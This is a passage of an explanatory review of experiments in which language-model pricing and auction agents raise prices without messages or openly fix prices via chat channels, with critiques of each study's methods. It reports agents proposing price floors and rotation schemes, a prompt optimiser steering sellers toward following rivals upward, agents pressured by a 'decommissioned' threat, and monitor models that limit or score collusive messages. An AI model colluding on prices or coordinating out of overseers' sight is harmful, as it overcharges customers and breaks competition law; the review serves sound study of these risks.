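Lin and colleagues argue that the agents did think about the rival, because they never went back to a product they had given up even though returning would have paid in the short run. But if the other firm kept making 60 units, a returning firm would make 20 and add only 200 a round to its 1,800. An agent might have stayed out because it expected retaliation, or it might have missed the opportunity. The agents' notes support both readings. One GPT-4.1 agent planned to watch for "sudden retaliation", while another said it was leaving because prices had fallen below cost. A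 Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent planned to return to a product it had left, which does not fit the claim that agents never re-enter.

In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, software engineers Jain and Kiran (2025) used Google's Gemini in a similar market to test the effect of the prompt's wording. In one version, they told each agent to dominate the market, outperform its competitor and use aggressive tactics. In the other, they referred to efficient decisions and balancing supply and demand. Agents given the efficiency version had split the two products completely after two rounds, while those given the aggressive version took five rounds to reach a partial split.

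Jain and Kiran suggest that a word like "efficiency" leads a model towards specialisation because its training texts praise it. A simpler explanation is that the aggressive prompt also told the agents to capture market share, and an agent that tries to do that will not hand a whole product to its rival. The experiment can't separate the effect of the tone from that of the goal, because the two prompts differ in at least five places, each setup ran for only ten rounds, and Jain and Kiran don't report the number of runs. As in the pricing experiments, the prompt that a company's lawyers would probably find more innocent, here the efficiency prompt, led to the faster split.

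### Prompts that a model rewrites

People wrote the prompts in the experiments described so far, but developers increasingly let a language model improve prompts. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, tested what happens when a model revises prompts to increase profit. Two GPT-5.2 agents sold one product each in four simulated markets, for 30 periods per market. A language model then revised the prompt eight times in sequence, once for each seller in each market, after reading the current prompt and that seller's record of prices, profits and notes. The agents then played again with the revised prompt. Tian ran three such rounds.

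Both sellers always had the same prompt, and the optimiser's goal was to raise their combined profit. Tian allowed the optimiser to give only general advice, without specific prices, so that it could not use the prompt to secretly pass the sellers a number.

The first round produced advice to think about price relative to the competitor's instead of looking for one best price. The second round added that it is often best to "ratchet" upwards when a competitor's prices drift upwards, keeping the same distance. The third round's advice was to charge a little less than the most expensive seller, avoid identical prices, and stop testing higher prices after a couple of weak results. None of this advice is a threat, but following a rival upwards comes closest to tacit collusion because it makes it safer to raise prices first.

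The final prompt wrongly warns of sudden drops in demand when two prices tie or when a seller becomes the most expensive. In Tian's demand model, sales can fall steeply as a price rises, but they never jump. An agent that expects such drops has a reason to leave its price unchanged. In Wu and Zeevi's simulations, sellers reached the competitive price when they kept experimenting enough, so a prompt that discourages experiments might preserve a high price even without fear of a price war.

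Even before optimisation, the GPT-5.2 agents priced above the competitive level, as agents did in Fish and colleagues' experiments, but their prices were less steady. After three rounds of optimisation, prices were steadier and the two sellers' profits were more equal. Their total profit had not changed significantly, but the average distance between each seller's profit and its share of the monopoly profit had shrunk (p = 0.03). Greater equality alone can shrink this distance. If a cartel would give each seller 34, two sellers that earn 40 and 20 are on average 10 away from that figure, while two that earn 30 each are only 4 away, though the total is the same. Tian's optimiser therefore made the high prices more stable, but the profit figures don't show that it made them more harmful.

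Prices were also steadier in four markets that the optimiser had not used. These markets had different demand parameters but the same type of demand and again two sellers, so the prompt is still untested in other kinds of market.

Tian's setup is like having a software vendor supply two competitors and tune one prompt to benefit both. The agents don't communicate, but the optimiser maximises their joint profit, as a cartel would. Two firms that each tuned a prompt for their own profit might get a different result, because in the experiment by Fish and colleagues, the seller whose prompt included the undercutting wording earned more than a rival whose prompt didn't.

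### Why the prices stay high

In all these experiments, the researchers know the competitive benchmark, so they can tell when prices or profits exceed it. They also control the channels between the sellers, so they can rule out an agreement by message. This is enough to show that two language-model agents with ordinary instructions can reach high prices without agreeing by message, and the finding now holds for GPT-5.2 as well as GPT-4.

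The cause of the high prices is much harder to establish, because two agents can produce the same price chart whether they fear a price war, share a habit or misjudge demand. The agents' written plans help only partly, because they rarely mention price wars.

An apparent price war after a price cut is not necessarily a punishment for the cut. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners like those of Calvano and colleagues and then disturbed their prices. In 914 pairs, both programs returned to the same pattern from any starting point. When the experimenters forced one program to raise its price, the other responded with the same apparent retaliation as after a cut, so the response can hardly be a punishment for undercutting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the high prices last because the programs never try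 the cuts that would be profitable. Calvano and colleagues had found that in about half the sessions of the experiment they examined most closely, neither program could have gained by changing its strategy, so the two studies disagree about how often a cut would have been profitable.

Settling such a question for language-model agents requires a forced-deviation test, like the 10% price cuts that Tran and Yu imposed in copies of their markets. Observing the agents at a stable price is not enough.

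## Experiments: different models, more sellers, other interfaces

Most agents in the experiments so far faced a copy of themselves with the same instructions and data. Competing firms will often be less alike. One may use a model from Google and another a model from OpenAI, or one may buy a feed of its rivals' prices while another sees only its own sales. Three studies from 2026 varied such features to find out which ones keep prices high.

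*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* begins with the threat that kept the two soap suppliers at 100, but lets a price cut go unnoticed some of the time. Suppose a seller earns H per period while both charge the high price, D in a period when it undercuts, and C once both compete. Holding firm pays if

δ ≥ (D − H) / [D − H + ρ × (H − C)]

where ρ is the chance that the rival notices the cut. With the soap suppliers' profits of 40, 20 and 0, this comes to 1/(1 + ρ), the same threshold as for secret discounts. Both sellers must meet the condition, so one impatient seller is enough to end the high price. And because ρ describes what the rival can see, poor data at one firm mainly tempts the other firm to cheat.

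### Patience and data

The researchers tested this in the familiar pricing game, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a small open model. Each agent's prompt gave a discount factor of either 0.95, for a patient seller, or 0, for one that should care only about the current period. A run ended once the two prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods at the latest. They ran each combination ten times.

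Two patient agents settled at an average price of 1.80, 22% above the competitive price, and two impatient agents settled at 1.47. Fish and colleagues had found that a vague preference for earlier profit hardly changed prices, so an explicit discount factor of zero seems to be a much stronger instruction.

A patient agent and an impatient one averaged 1.62, or 10% above the competitive price. This is lower, as the model predicts, but the predicted price was 1.47. In the run the study describes in detail, the impatient agent charged about 1.60 and the patient one 1.65. By the demand formula, the most profitable price for a single period against 1.65 is about 1.55, so the impatient agent was behaving roughly as a short-sighted seller should. The patient agent wrote in its notes about avoiding price wars, and it apparently preferred being undercut to starting one.

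In the next test both agents were patient, but one saw only its own prices, sales and profits. The average price fell to 1.58, which is 7% above the competitive level. In the documented run, the agent with less data stayed at 1.60. The other tried a higher price, got no response and settled at 1.55.

The better-informed agent did the undercutting, as the model predicts. A likely explanation is that the agent with less data never saw its rival's attempts to raise the price and so had nothing to follow. The better-informed agent was probably not counting on escaping notice. If one of two sellers at 1.80 makes the most profitable cut, to about 1.61, the other seller can notice without seeing any price, because its sales drop from 41 customers to 28. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a permanent price war as the penalty, even a 2% chance of discovery would make that cut unprofitable.

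The researchers repeated these comparisons with GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model from OpenAI, in five runs each. Two patient agents charged an average of 2.31, well above the monopoly price. The average fell to 2.00 when one agent was impatient and to 2.09 when the agents had unequal data. The researchers count this as weaker collusion, and customers did pay less. But the difference between the agents also brought the sellers closer to a cartel's profit, because a price of 2.31 drove away too many customers. If both sellers charged the average price, each would earn about 24 per period at 2.31 and about 33 at 2.00, compared with 34 in a perfect cartel.

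A difference in size mattered less. When the researchers paired the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a 14-billion-parameter version, the average price was 1.78, almost the same as for two large models, but prices took 458 periods to settle instead of 195.

### More than two sellers

The study reports prices 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level for three, four and five patient agents. It measures all of them against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as the number of sellers rises, so these figures understate the overcharge. The correct benchmark for each number of sellers can be calculated from the demand formula.

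| Sellers | Competitive price | Cartel price | Agents' price | Reported increase | Increase over the right benchmark | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% | 0.26 |

Three agents charged exactly the cartel price of 2.00. This may be partly luck, since sellers could easily converge on a round number. With four or more sellers, prices fell but stayed above the competitive level.

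The study concludes that collusion failed with five sellers because their prices never stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods. That criterion measures how close the prices are, whatever their level, and it gets harder to meet as sellers are added, because two sellers form one pair and five form ten. The 1.51 is the average of the lowest price in each run's final period, so the typical price may have been higher. Impatience can't explain the difficulty, because by the soap market's threshold of 1 − 1/n, a discount factor of 0.95 would be enough to sustain collusion among 20 suppliers. The agents' notes suggest that they were unsure what the others would do.

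### Rivals that are not language models

The same researchers matched a patient agent with a Q-learner, the older kind of pricing program that Calvano and colleagues studied. They first trained each Q-learner against another, then either froze it or let it keep learning while it competed with the agent. In 20 runs, the two prices never settled. In the final period, the lower price averaged 1.51 with frozen Q-learners (2% above the competitive level) and 1.58 with those that kept learning (8% above).

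The study attributes this to Q-learners' inability to interpret an agent's attempts to signal cooperation. But each Q-learner had also learned to price against a very different opponent. A frozen Q-learner could not adjust to a new one, and 1,000 periods are very few for Q-learning, which usually needs hundreds of thousands.

A much simpler program had the opposite effect in an experiment from *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's main market, the cheapest seller gets every customer, each unit costs the seller 0.10, and no customer pays more than 0.36. One seller followed a fixed rule, raising its price by one step after a sale and lowering it by one step after a period without sales. The other was an agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. From the third period on, the agent matched the rule-based seller's price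 exactly. The two then split the customers, so the rule-based seller always made a sale and kept raising its price. Both reached 0.36 in period 21 and stayed there. This was a single run, but it shows that a rival can end up at a high price without understanding any signal, as long as it reacts predictably.

### Four model families

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) compared the cheapest models from four companies: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee turned off their step-by-step reasoning or set it to the minimum. Every market had four sellers. Each agent saw the last 20 periods and could leave itself two notes of up to 40 words for the next period. Lee tested four copies of each model, every pair of models with two copies of each, and all four models together. Each of these 11 line-ups had 20 runs of 200 periods.

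Lee's main score uses profit instead of price. It is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the cartel profit, so it gives the share of a cartel's extra profit that the sellers captured in the last 50 periods.

| Four copies of | Average price | Profit score | Runs near the cartel profit | Runs priced far above the cartel level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 17 of 20 | 0 |
| Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 16 of 20 | 4 |
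| DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 5 of 20 | 0 |
| GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 4 of 20 | 14 |

GPT's score was negative because its copies' prices drifted to around 3 in most runs, where few customers buy, not because the copies competed. GPT-5-mini had also gone past the monopoly price in the two-seller market, so this may be a weakness of small OpenAI models of that generation. In four runs, the Gemini agents all opened at 3.00 and stayed there. They described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although each earned less than half the competitive profit. On average, customers were worse off in the Gemini and GPT markets than they would have been under a cartel.

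Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run of every line-up, and Claude at 2.50. Both lowered their prices for about 30 periods, then almost stopped changing them. During that time, each responded to about half of new undercuts by cutting its own price. Afterwards, Gemini did so 22% of the time and Claude 18%, so a rival that priced a few cents lower could usually keep its gain. These high prices seem to last because the agents stop reacting, so they might not count as collusion under Tran and Yu's definition, which requires enforcement. However, Lee did not force any large price cuts, which the agents might have punished.

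Mixing models had no consistent effect. The average score was 0.31 across all mixed markets and 0.40 across the unmixed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini and Claude together scored 0.92, higher than either alone, and Gemini and DeepSeek scored 0.73, compared with an average of 0.48 for their separate markets. But Claude and DeepSeek scored 0.33, below their separate average of 0.52. With one copy of each model, the score fell to 0.02 and the average price was 1.41, not far above the competitive price of 1.33.

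Lee suggests that Gemini starts and settles at a high price, and that the other sellers settle near it unless too many of them pull the price down first. This fits the pattern, but the evidence for any single combination is weak. On Lee's main statistical test, none of the seven mixed line-ups differs significantly from its unmixed counterparts after correction for the number of comparisons. The evidence on stability is stronger, as prices settled in 102 of 120 runs without GPT but in only 11 of 100 runs with it.

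The model that raised the price did not profit the most. When two models shared a market, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. In the markets that Gemini shared with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. This six-cent difference was enough to give the DeepSeek sellers a profit score of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the Gemini sellers. With all four models in one market, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

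### What the agent sees

Bichler and colleagues kept the model the same and changed the deployment interface, meaning what an agent sees, how often it acts and how it formats its answers. In their first interface, which follows Fish and colleagues, the agent sees a record of each past period, including the rival's prices, and sets a new price every period.

With the second interface, the agent acts only once every 25 periods. It never sees the rival's prices, only a summary of its own average sales and profit at each of 21 possible prices. The agent answers with a probability for each price, and the software draws its prices from this distribution until the next decision. A firm might choose this interface simply because it needs far fewer calls to the model.

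In the market where the cheapest seller gets every customer, two agents with the first interface kept prices so high that customers received 15% of the surplus. With the second interface, customers received 95%. The prompts also differed, as the first interface used Fish and colleagues' profit wording and the second used neutral wording. But agents given the profit wording with summaries and a decision every 50 periods also ended near the competitive price, so the wording cannot explain the gap.

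To find out which part of the interface mattered, Bichler and colleagues returned to the two-seller pricing game with a monopoly price of 1.92 and changed parts of the interface separately and in combination, with five runs for each variant. Asking for a distribution of prices instead of a single price left prices at about the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the collusion index, as did replacing the raw record with a summary. Making both of these changes lowered it further, and adding a distribution and a decision every 50 periods brought it to 0.13. Results varied widely between runs, so the order of these effects is more reliable than their size.

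In this case, the agents' notes changed along with their behavior. With raw records and visible prices, the agents discussed the rival in 96 to 99% of their notes, for example how it might react to a price cut. With summaries and hidden prices, they did so in only 3 to 6%, and most notes were about which of the agent's own prices had led to sales.

Bichler and colleagues also wrote a simple formula that imitates an agent with the second interface. It gives each price a score:

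score = recent profit at that price − penalty for recent failures − penalty for each step above the current price

The "current price" is the one the agent has used most often recently. The formula shifts some probability towards the prices with the best scores and otherwise keeps to the agent's recent prices. When the researchers fitted it to the agents' decisions, the penalty for failures was close to zero, so the downward drift comes from caution about going higher. Across seven kinds of opponent, the formula's final prices were within 0.02 of the agent's on average.

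A seller could profit from using the second interface, even though it leads to low prices when copies of the agent compete with each other. Over 2,000 periods against four standard learning programs, the agent earned 71 to 72% of the two sellers' combined profit, mostly by undercutting programs that were still experimenting.

### A high anchor and a seller just below it

Bichler and colleagues also put the two interfaces in one market. They paired an agent that had the first interface with one that read summaries and gave distributions, but acted every period. When each could see the other's prices, both charged low, volatile prices for about 45 periods and then moved to the top of the range. In the last 100 periods, the first agent always charged the maximum of 0.36, even though the second undercut it by one step a third of the time and won every customer when it did. The second charged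 the maximum in the other periods and took 66% of the profit.

Bichler and colleagues call this pattern anchor-and-harvest, in which one seller holds or keeps restoring a high price and another sells just below it. When they hid the first agent's prices from the second, the pattern became a cycle. The first agent raised its price, the second followed from below, guided by its own sales, and the first occasionally undercut the second to win back customers. The average price fell from 0.36 to 0.26, still far above the top of the competitive range, 0.126. The second agent earned 71% of the profit despite having less information.

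These results come from one 300-period run per set-up, and other runs show that the roles can easily change. When two agents posted single prices and saw each other's, but only one read summaries, the one with summaries took 86% of the profit. When GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, replaced Gemini and reasoning was set to medium, the agent without summaries took 96%.

### Whether variety lowers prices

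*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* presents differences between sellers as a natural obstacle to collusion, while Lee finds that mixing models does not generally reduce it. The two studies varied different things. In the fragility study, prices fell when agents built on one model had different goals or different data, and when the rival was another kind of program. Lee changed only the model and gave every agent the same goal and data. The fragility study's only test close to Lee's used a large and a small model, and it also found no clear effect on the price. Lee cites a two-seller experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which models from different companies colluded about as much as copies of one model. A regulator hoping to use variety as a safeguard would need to know how the sellers differ.

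The number of sellers also has a less consistent effect than the fragility study suggests. If its four DeepSeek agents all charged their average price of 1.63, they would score about 0.57 on Lee's profit measure. In the same market, four Claude agents scored 0.79 and four GPT agents scored below zero, so the choice of model made a larger difference than most textbooks would predict from adding a fourth seller to three. In single runs by Bichler and colleagues, three agents with the first interface ended at an average price of 0.26, while four charged the maximum of 0.36. Only the three-seller markets with both kinds of interface ended near the competitive price.

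Hiding a rival's prices from one agent lowered the average price in both markets, but the results differed on which agent benefited. In the fragility study, the better-informed agent undercut the other. In Bichler and colleagues' single runs, the less-informed agent took 71% of the profit when it answered with distributions. When it posted single prices, its better-informed rival undercut it in most of the late periods and took 75%.

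| Factor | Effect on prices | Study | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two agents is impatient | Lower, but still above competitive | *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* | Moderate: ten runs, plus five with a second model |
| One of two agents cannot see the rival's prices | Lower, but still above competitive | *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*; Bichler and colleagues | Moderate: same direction in both, but only single runs in the second |
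| Neither agent sees the rival's prices, or both read summaries | Much lower | Bichler and colleagues | Moderate: five runs per variant, with wide variation |
| Answering with a distribution instead of a price | Little or none | Bichler and colleagues | Moderate: five runs, one model |
| More sellers | Highest with three, lower with four and five | *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* | Moderate for one model; single runs by Bichler and colleagues differ |
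| Choice of model | Very large differences | Lee | Strong for these four cheap models: 20 runs each |
| Mixing model families | No consistent direction; low with all four | Lee | Moderate overall, weak for any one combination |
| Large and small version of one model | Almost none, but slower to settle | *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* | Limited: ten runs, one pair |
| A Q-learner as the rival | Close to competitive | *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* | Limited: 20 runs, but the Q-learners had trained against other opponents |
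| A rival that raises its price after each sale | Up to the maximum | Bichler and colleagues | Weak: one run |
| Two agents with different interfaces | High, with unequal profits | Bichler and colleagues | Weak: single runs |

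## Experiments: sellers' agents that can talk to each other

The sellers' agents described so far could influence each other only through their prices. Software for running several agents together often also lets them message each other, and a developer may leave this feature on without much thought. If the agents use it to agree on a price, their collusion is explicit rather than tacit.

If the two soap suppliers promise each other to ask 100 euros, each is still tempted to undercut the other. Economists call such promises cheap talk, because they cost nothing to make and aren't binding. But talking can help the suppliers agree at once on one of the many prices that the threat of a price war could sustain, and arrange to take turns winning the order.

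Cheap talk seems to help people even more. Suppose both suppliers know that December is the last month. Neither has a reason to hold its price in December, so a threat to cut prices then can't deter a cut in November, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier month back to January. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) cites work by Fonseca and Normann in which people who could communicate colluded even where this reasoning rules collusion out. Most of the experiments below also last a fixed number of rounds.

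### An auction with five buyers and five sellers

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compared the same market with and without messages. In a double auction, buyers bid and sellers ask at the same time, as on a stock exchange. Five buyers and five sellers, all language-model agents, traded metal by the lot for 30 rounds. Each lot cost its seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer.

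In each round, every agent could offer to trade one lot. The software matched the highest bids with the lowest asks. A matched pair traded if the bid was at least as high as the ask, and the price was halfway between the two. The agents kept a memory and a page of strategy notes. In the main version, each seller could also send one message per round to all the other sellers, and the prompt did not suggest what to write.

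Agrawal and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to run ten sessions in which sellers could message each other and ten in which they couldn't. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without. Sellers that could talk kept asking for more than $90 on average, and their asks grew more alike over time. Without messages, asks above $90 disappeared after the first ten rounds. The evidence on trade prices is weaker than the evidence on asks, because the 95% confidence intervals for the two trade prices overlap.

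| Sellers | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Lots traded, out of 150 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| GPT-4.1, messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| The same, with oversight | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| The same, with urgency | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| The same, with both | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |
| GPT-4.1, messages, buyers of both models | $91.44 | $603 | 53 |
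| Three GPT-4.1 and two Claude, same buyers | $89.37 | $638 | 68 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, same buyers | $88.63 | $536 | 62 |

Sellers that could talk earned less in total, although this difference is also uncertain. The last column of the table is a rough estimate of how much they sold, calculated by dividing total profit by average profit per lot. By this estimate, messages nearly halved the number of trades, because the sellers held out for prices that buyers refused. Every missed trade wastes $20 that a buyer and a seller could have shared. The buyers' combined gain fell from about $980 to $410, mostly because of missed trades rather than higher prices.

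Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between cost and value. But with five identical sellers and five identical buyers, there is a buyer for every seller at any price from $80 to $100. Unlike a soap supplier, a seller doesn't have to undercut anyone to make a sale. The market is closer to a pay dispute, in which two groups argue over how to split a gain, and messages may just have helped one group hold out. The sellers also started high, because the researchers set the opening asks to random numbers between $95 and $100 and the opening bids to numbers between $80 and $85.

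The researchers also had a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, rate each seller's private reasoning for signs of coordination on a scale from 1 to 4. Ratings were higher when sellers could talk. The ratings were very consistent when the model rated the same rounds repeatedly, but that doesn't show they were accurate. The model did not see the sellers' messages, but the sellers' notes often discussed those messages, which could raise the ratings even if the sellers priced no differently.

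In the model comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers lowered their asks more readily than GPT-4.1 sellers to get a trade. Mixed groups of sellers earned the most on average. The confidence intervals overlap for both price and profit, so the comparison is weak evidence about which group costs buyers more.

A message from the company's chief executive had a much larger effect. The executive urged the seller to keep healthy margins or be "decommissioned", and the average price rose to $96.26. Agrawal and colleagues interpret this as pressure that leads sellers to collude, and sellers did write to each other about staying disciplined. But the message also said that management was tracking the average price of closed trades. A seller judged on that figure should turn down low bids even if it sells very little, whether or not the others do the same. The researchers did not test the message on sellers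 that couldn't talk to each other, so it is unclear how much of the price increase depended on coordination.

Oversight lowered the average price. A second model read the sellers' messages, and the sellers knew they could lose their trading licence for colluding. Once the overseer gave its highest score, every seller's messages were limited to five characters. The average price fell to $86.24, slightly below the price without messages, although some sellers still sent "wait" or a downward arrow. When the sellers also had the chief executive's message, the price rose back to $96.16. Oversight may work differently with other models. Anto and Vazquez found in *Oversight is Not Compliance* that the most effective intervention in a two-seller pricing game depended on the model.

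### How quickly sellers agree

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents. All the agents paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on price floors by the third round. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which niche.

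The sellers agreed much faster than they adjusted in the experiments without messages. This is more striking given the number of sellers, since eight suppliers in the soap market would need a discount factor of at least 0.875 to resist undercutting each other. An agreement reached in round 3 might still collapse in round 10, though, and Anthropic doesn't report how long the floors lasted or how high they were.

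Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by using a public price board, and Anthropic counts this as collusion too. But sellers with the same costs can also end up with identical prices when they compete fiercely, at or just above the wholesale price. Anthropic does not report the number of runs or the price level, which would show whether the agents were colluding or competing.

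Matching prices could also come from a habit the agents share. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code. Such similarity doesn't always help agents cooperate. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do. The agents could talk, but they all betrayed each other at the same moment and earned much less as a result.

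Sellers that can message each other don't always use the messages to raise prices. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had three sellers compete for ten rounds in a market where the cheapest one makes the sale and each unit costs the seller 10. The sellers could send each other a short message in every round. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices kept rising or the sale price stayed at 15 or more. Only 4 of 15 runs met this definition. In the others, prices fell or fluctuated at a low level.

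Talk may even lower prices. In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann (2026), of Brazil's competition authority CADE, tested pairs of sellers for which the competitive price is 6 and the cartel price is 8. They compared Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model. In some runs, the prompt encouraged each agent to "actively explore" its price to obtain more profit. The table gives each seller's median price.

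| Model and language of the prompt | Neutral prompt, no talk | "Explore" prompt, no talk | "Explore" prompt, talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, English | 6.80 and 6.20 | 7.30 and 7.30 | 6.79 and 6.82 |
| Gemini, Portuguese | 7.10 and 7.00 | 8.30 and 8.30 | 4.95 and 5.44 |
| Sabiá-3, Portuguese | 7.49 and 7.36 | 7.01 and 8.90 | 7.02 and 7.21 |

When the agents could talk, the medians fell in five of six cases and stayed about the same in the sixth. Prices took about 150 rounds to settle above the competitive level, so a slow start explains at least part of the difference. Some agents also raised concerns about collusion while talking. Perhaps a model that would quietly follow a rival's price becomes more cautious when collusion is discussed openly, because its training texts and safety training treat price-fixing as wrong. The figures come from single runs that Neves and Bussmann chose as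 representative, so they can't establish this explanation.

Agrawal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Wu, Peng and colleagues in which, as in their own, sellers that could talk settled on significantly higher prices. The effect of letting sellers talk therefore seems to depend on the model, the prompt and the market. Anthropic's agents may have agreed so much faster than Neves and Bussmann's because they were probably newer, but Anthropic doesn't name the models in its pricing game.

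### Cartels in a chat

Mazur's *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, an informal study posted on the forum LessWrong, tested 13 models in another double auction. Three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds. They could see past trades but not each other's current offers. As in the auction by Agrawal and colleagues, the trade price was halfway between the bid and the ask. The agents could send messages, including private ones, to both buyers and sellers. The prompt compared the channel to WhatsApp and allowed the agents to stay silent.

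Many sellers used the channel to fix prices openly. One seller running on OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed that it ask 70 and its rival 71, so that it would win that round, and that they swap roles in the next. Others proposed minimum prices and asked their rivals to confirm them. No prompt told them to do this, so the messages are good evidence that ordinary models will propose a cartel if they have a profit goal and a channel for talking to each other.

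It is harder to say how often this happened. Mazur had OpenAI's reasoning model o3 read the logs and give each agent an "illegality" score out of 10. xAI's Grok 4 scored 7 or more in 75% of its games, while Grok 3 Beta did so in 19%. The scores reflect o3's opinion of each agent's conduct and don't show whether customers paid more. An agent could score highly for proposals that its rivals ignored, and Mazur does not compare prices with those in games without chat. o3 was also one of the 13 models, and it received a high score in 51% of its games.

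Some high scores are for conduct that is hard to classify. When Mazur stopped sellers from messaging each other, some made arrangements with buyers instead. A seller running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 told a buyer that it would ask 40 if the buyer bid 64, for a price of 52. This got 9 out of 10 from o3, although it isn't a cartel among sellers. A buyer and a seller who agree on a price are ordinarily just making a deal, but in this auction a very low ask and a very high bid presumably put the pair ahead of other traders, who might then miss a sale, and that may well be unfair to them.

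*Colosseum* (2026) studies agents that are supposed to cooperate on a task, and measures how much worse the group does when some of them form a coalition. Most of the models tended to collude when they had a secret channel. But *Colosseum* also describes "collusion on paper", in which agents plan to collude in their messages and then often act otherwise. In slides about the work from *Cooperative AI seminar*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues report that a judge model predicted collusion inaccurately in some cases, and in others predicted collusion that the results did not support. Reading the messages is a good way to find proposals to collude, but measuring the harm requires data on prices and completed trades.

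### When the agents stop talking

Suppose that in January the soap suppliers' agents use a shared channel to agree on a price of 90. The company that runs the channel closes it in February, but in June both agents still ask 90, and each would match any cut by the other. Since February they have only watched each other's prices, which looks like tacit collusion. But they might never have reached 90 without the conversation in January.

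Reid and colleagues call collusion tacit only if the agents converge solely by observing each other, so by their definition the price in June is still the result of explicit collusion. The agents' notes may even contain the agreement, in which case the agents kept what they learned from the conversation after the channel closed. The company could have prevented the agreement in January by closing the channel, but by June it would also have to clear the agents' notes. Even that might not help if each agent can see from past prices that matching its rival is profitable.

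An experimenter could separate these causes by running copies of the same market. In the first copy, the agents can never talk to each other. In the second, they can talk only until they agree on a price. In the third, they also lose every record of the conversation at that point, but keep the price history. If the price falls in the third copy but not in the second, the remembered agreement was keeping it high. If it stays high in both, the agents can probably keep it there by watching prices alone, although the experimenter would have to force one agent to cut its price to see whether the others punish cheating.

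None of these studies makes that comparison. Anthropic does not state whether the agents that matched prices on the public board had talked beforehand, so they may have been carrying out an old agreement. Any collusion between new agents would have been tacit. The oversight test by Agrawal and colleagues comes closer, because sellers first talked freely and were then limited to five characters. Prices were low, but the sellers had also been threatened with losing their licence, so it is unclear whether losing the channel was the cause.

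Sellers can also signal through their prices. A seller in the double auction might lower its ask by one cent during a standstill to show that it wants to cooperate. Agrawal and colleagues count this as tacit collusion, while Reid and colleagues have a separate category for covert signals, which can include the size or timing of a bid. Huang and colleagues classify their whole game as tacit collusion, even though the sellers could message each other and any price floor they agreed on that way would be explicit collusion. The percentage of "collusive" runs may therefore cover quite different conduct from one study to another.

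### How much the profit instruction matters

All of these pricing and auction experiments gave the sellers a profit goal, but most of the prompts went further. Mazur's prompt told each agent that it was "solely" an execution algorithm and that another system handled strategy and risk checks. An agent could reasonably conclude that obeying competition law was somebody else's job. The prompt never mentioned collusion, but it gave the agent less reason to refuse to collude than an employee would have.

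In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, sellers with a profit goal and a channel for talking to each other did not always collude. When the basic prompt asked them to maximise their total profit, one run in five was collusive. None of the five runs was collusive when the prompt also advised sellers to value long-term returns, and three were when it added a patient, reward-seeking personality to that advice. With only five runs per prompt, these differences could be due to chance. Neves and Bussmann's single runs suggest that a sentence about exploring prices can matter more than a conversation, since it raised five of the six medians before the sellers could talk.

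Agrawal and colleagues expected capable models to take the communication channel itself as a nudge towards collusion, even though the prompt did not suggest using it that way. An agent told to maximise profit has few other uses for a channel that reaches only its competitors. Two manufacturers would not normally set up such a channel for their sales agents, but a marketplace that hosts both agents might, for instance so that they can arrange deliveries. With a legitimate reason to talk, the agents might discuss prices less often, or they might discuss them while arranging deliveries. None of these experiments gave sellers another reason to talk, and none compared a pure profit goal with an instruction that also covered customers or the law. Mazur lists an explicit ban on coordinating prices as a test for future work.

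## Experiments: a buyer's agent against a seller's agent

Customers can send their own agents to bargain with the sellers' agents. Suppose the hotel's agent negotiates with a single supplier over one crate of soap. The supplier's reservation price is 60 euros and the hotel's is 100, so they have a surplus of 40 euros to divide. At a price of 80 euros, each principal gets 20.

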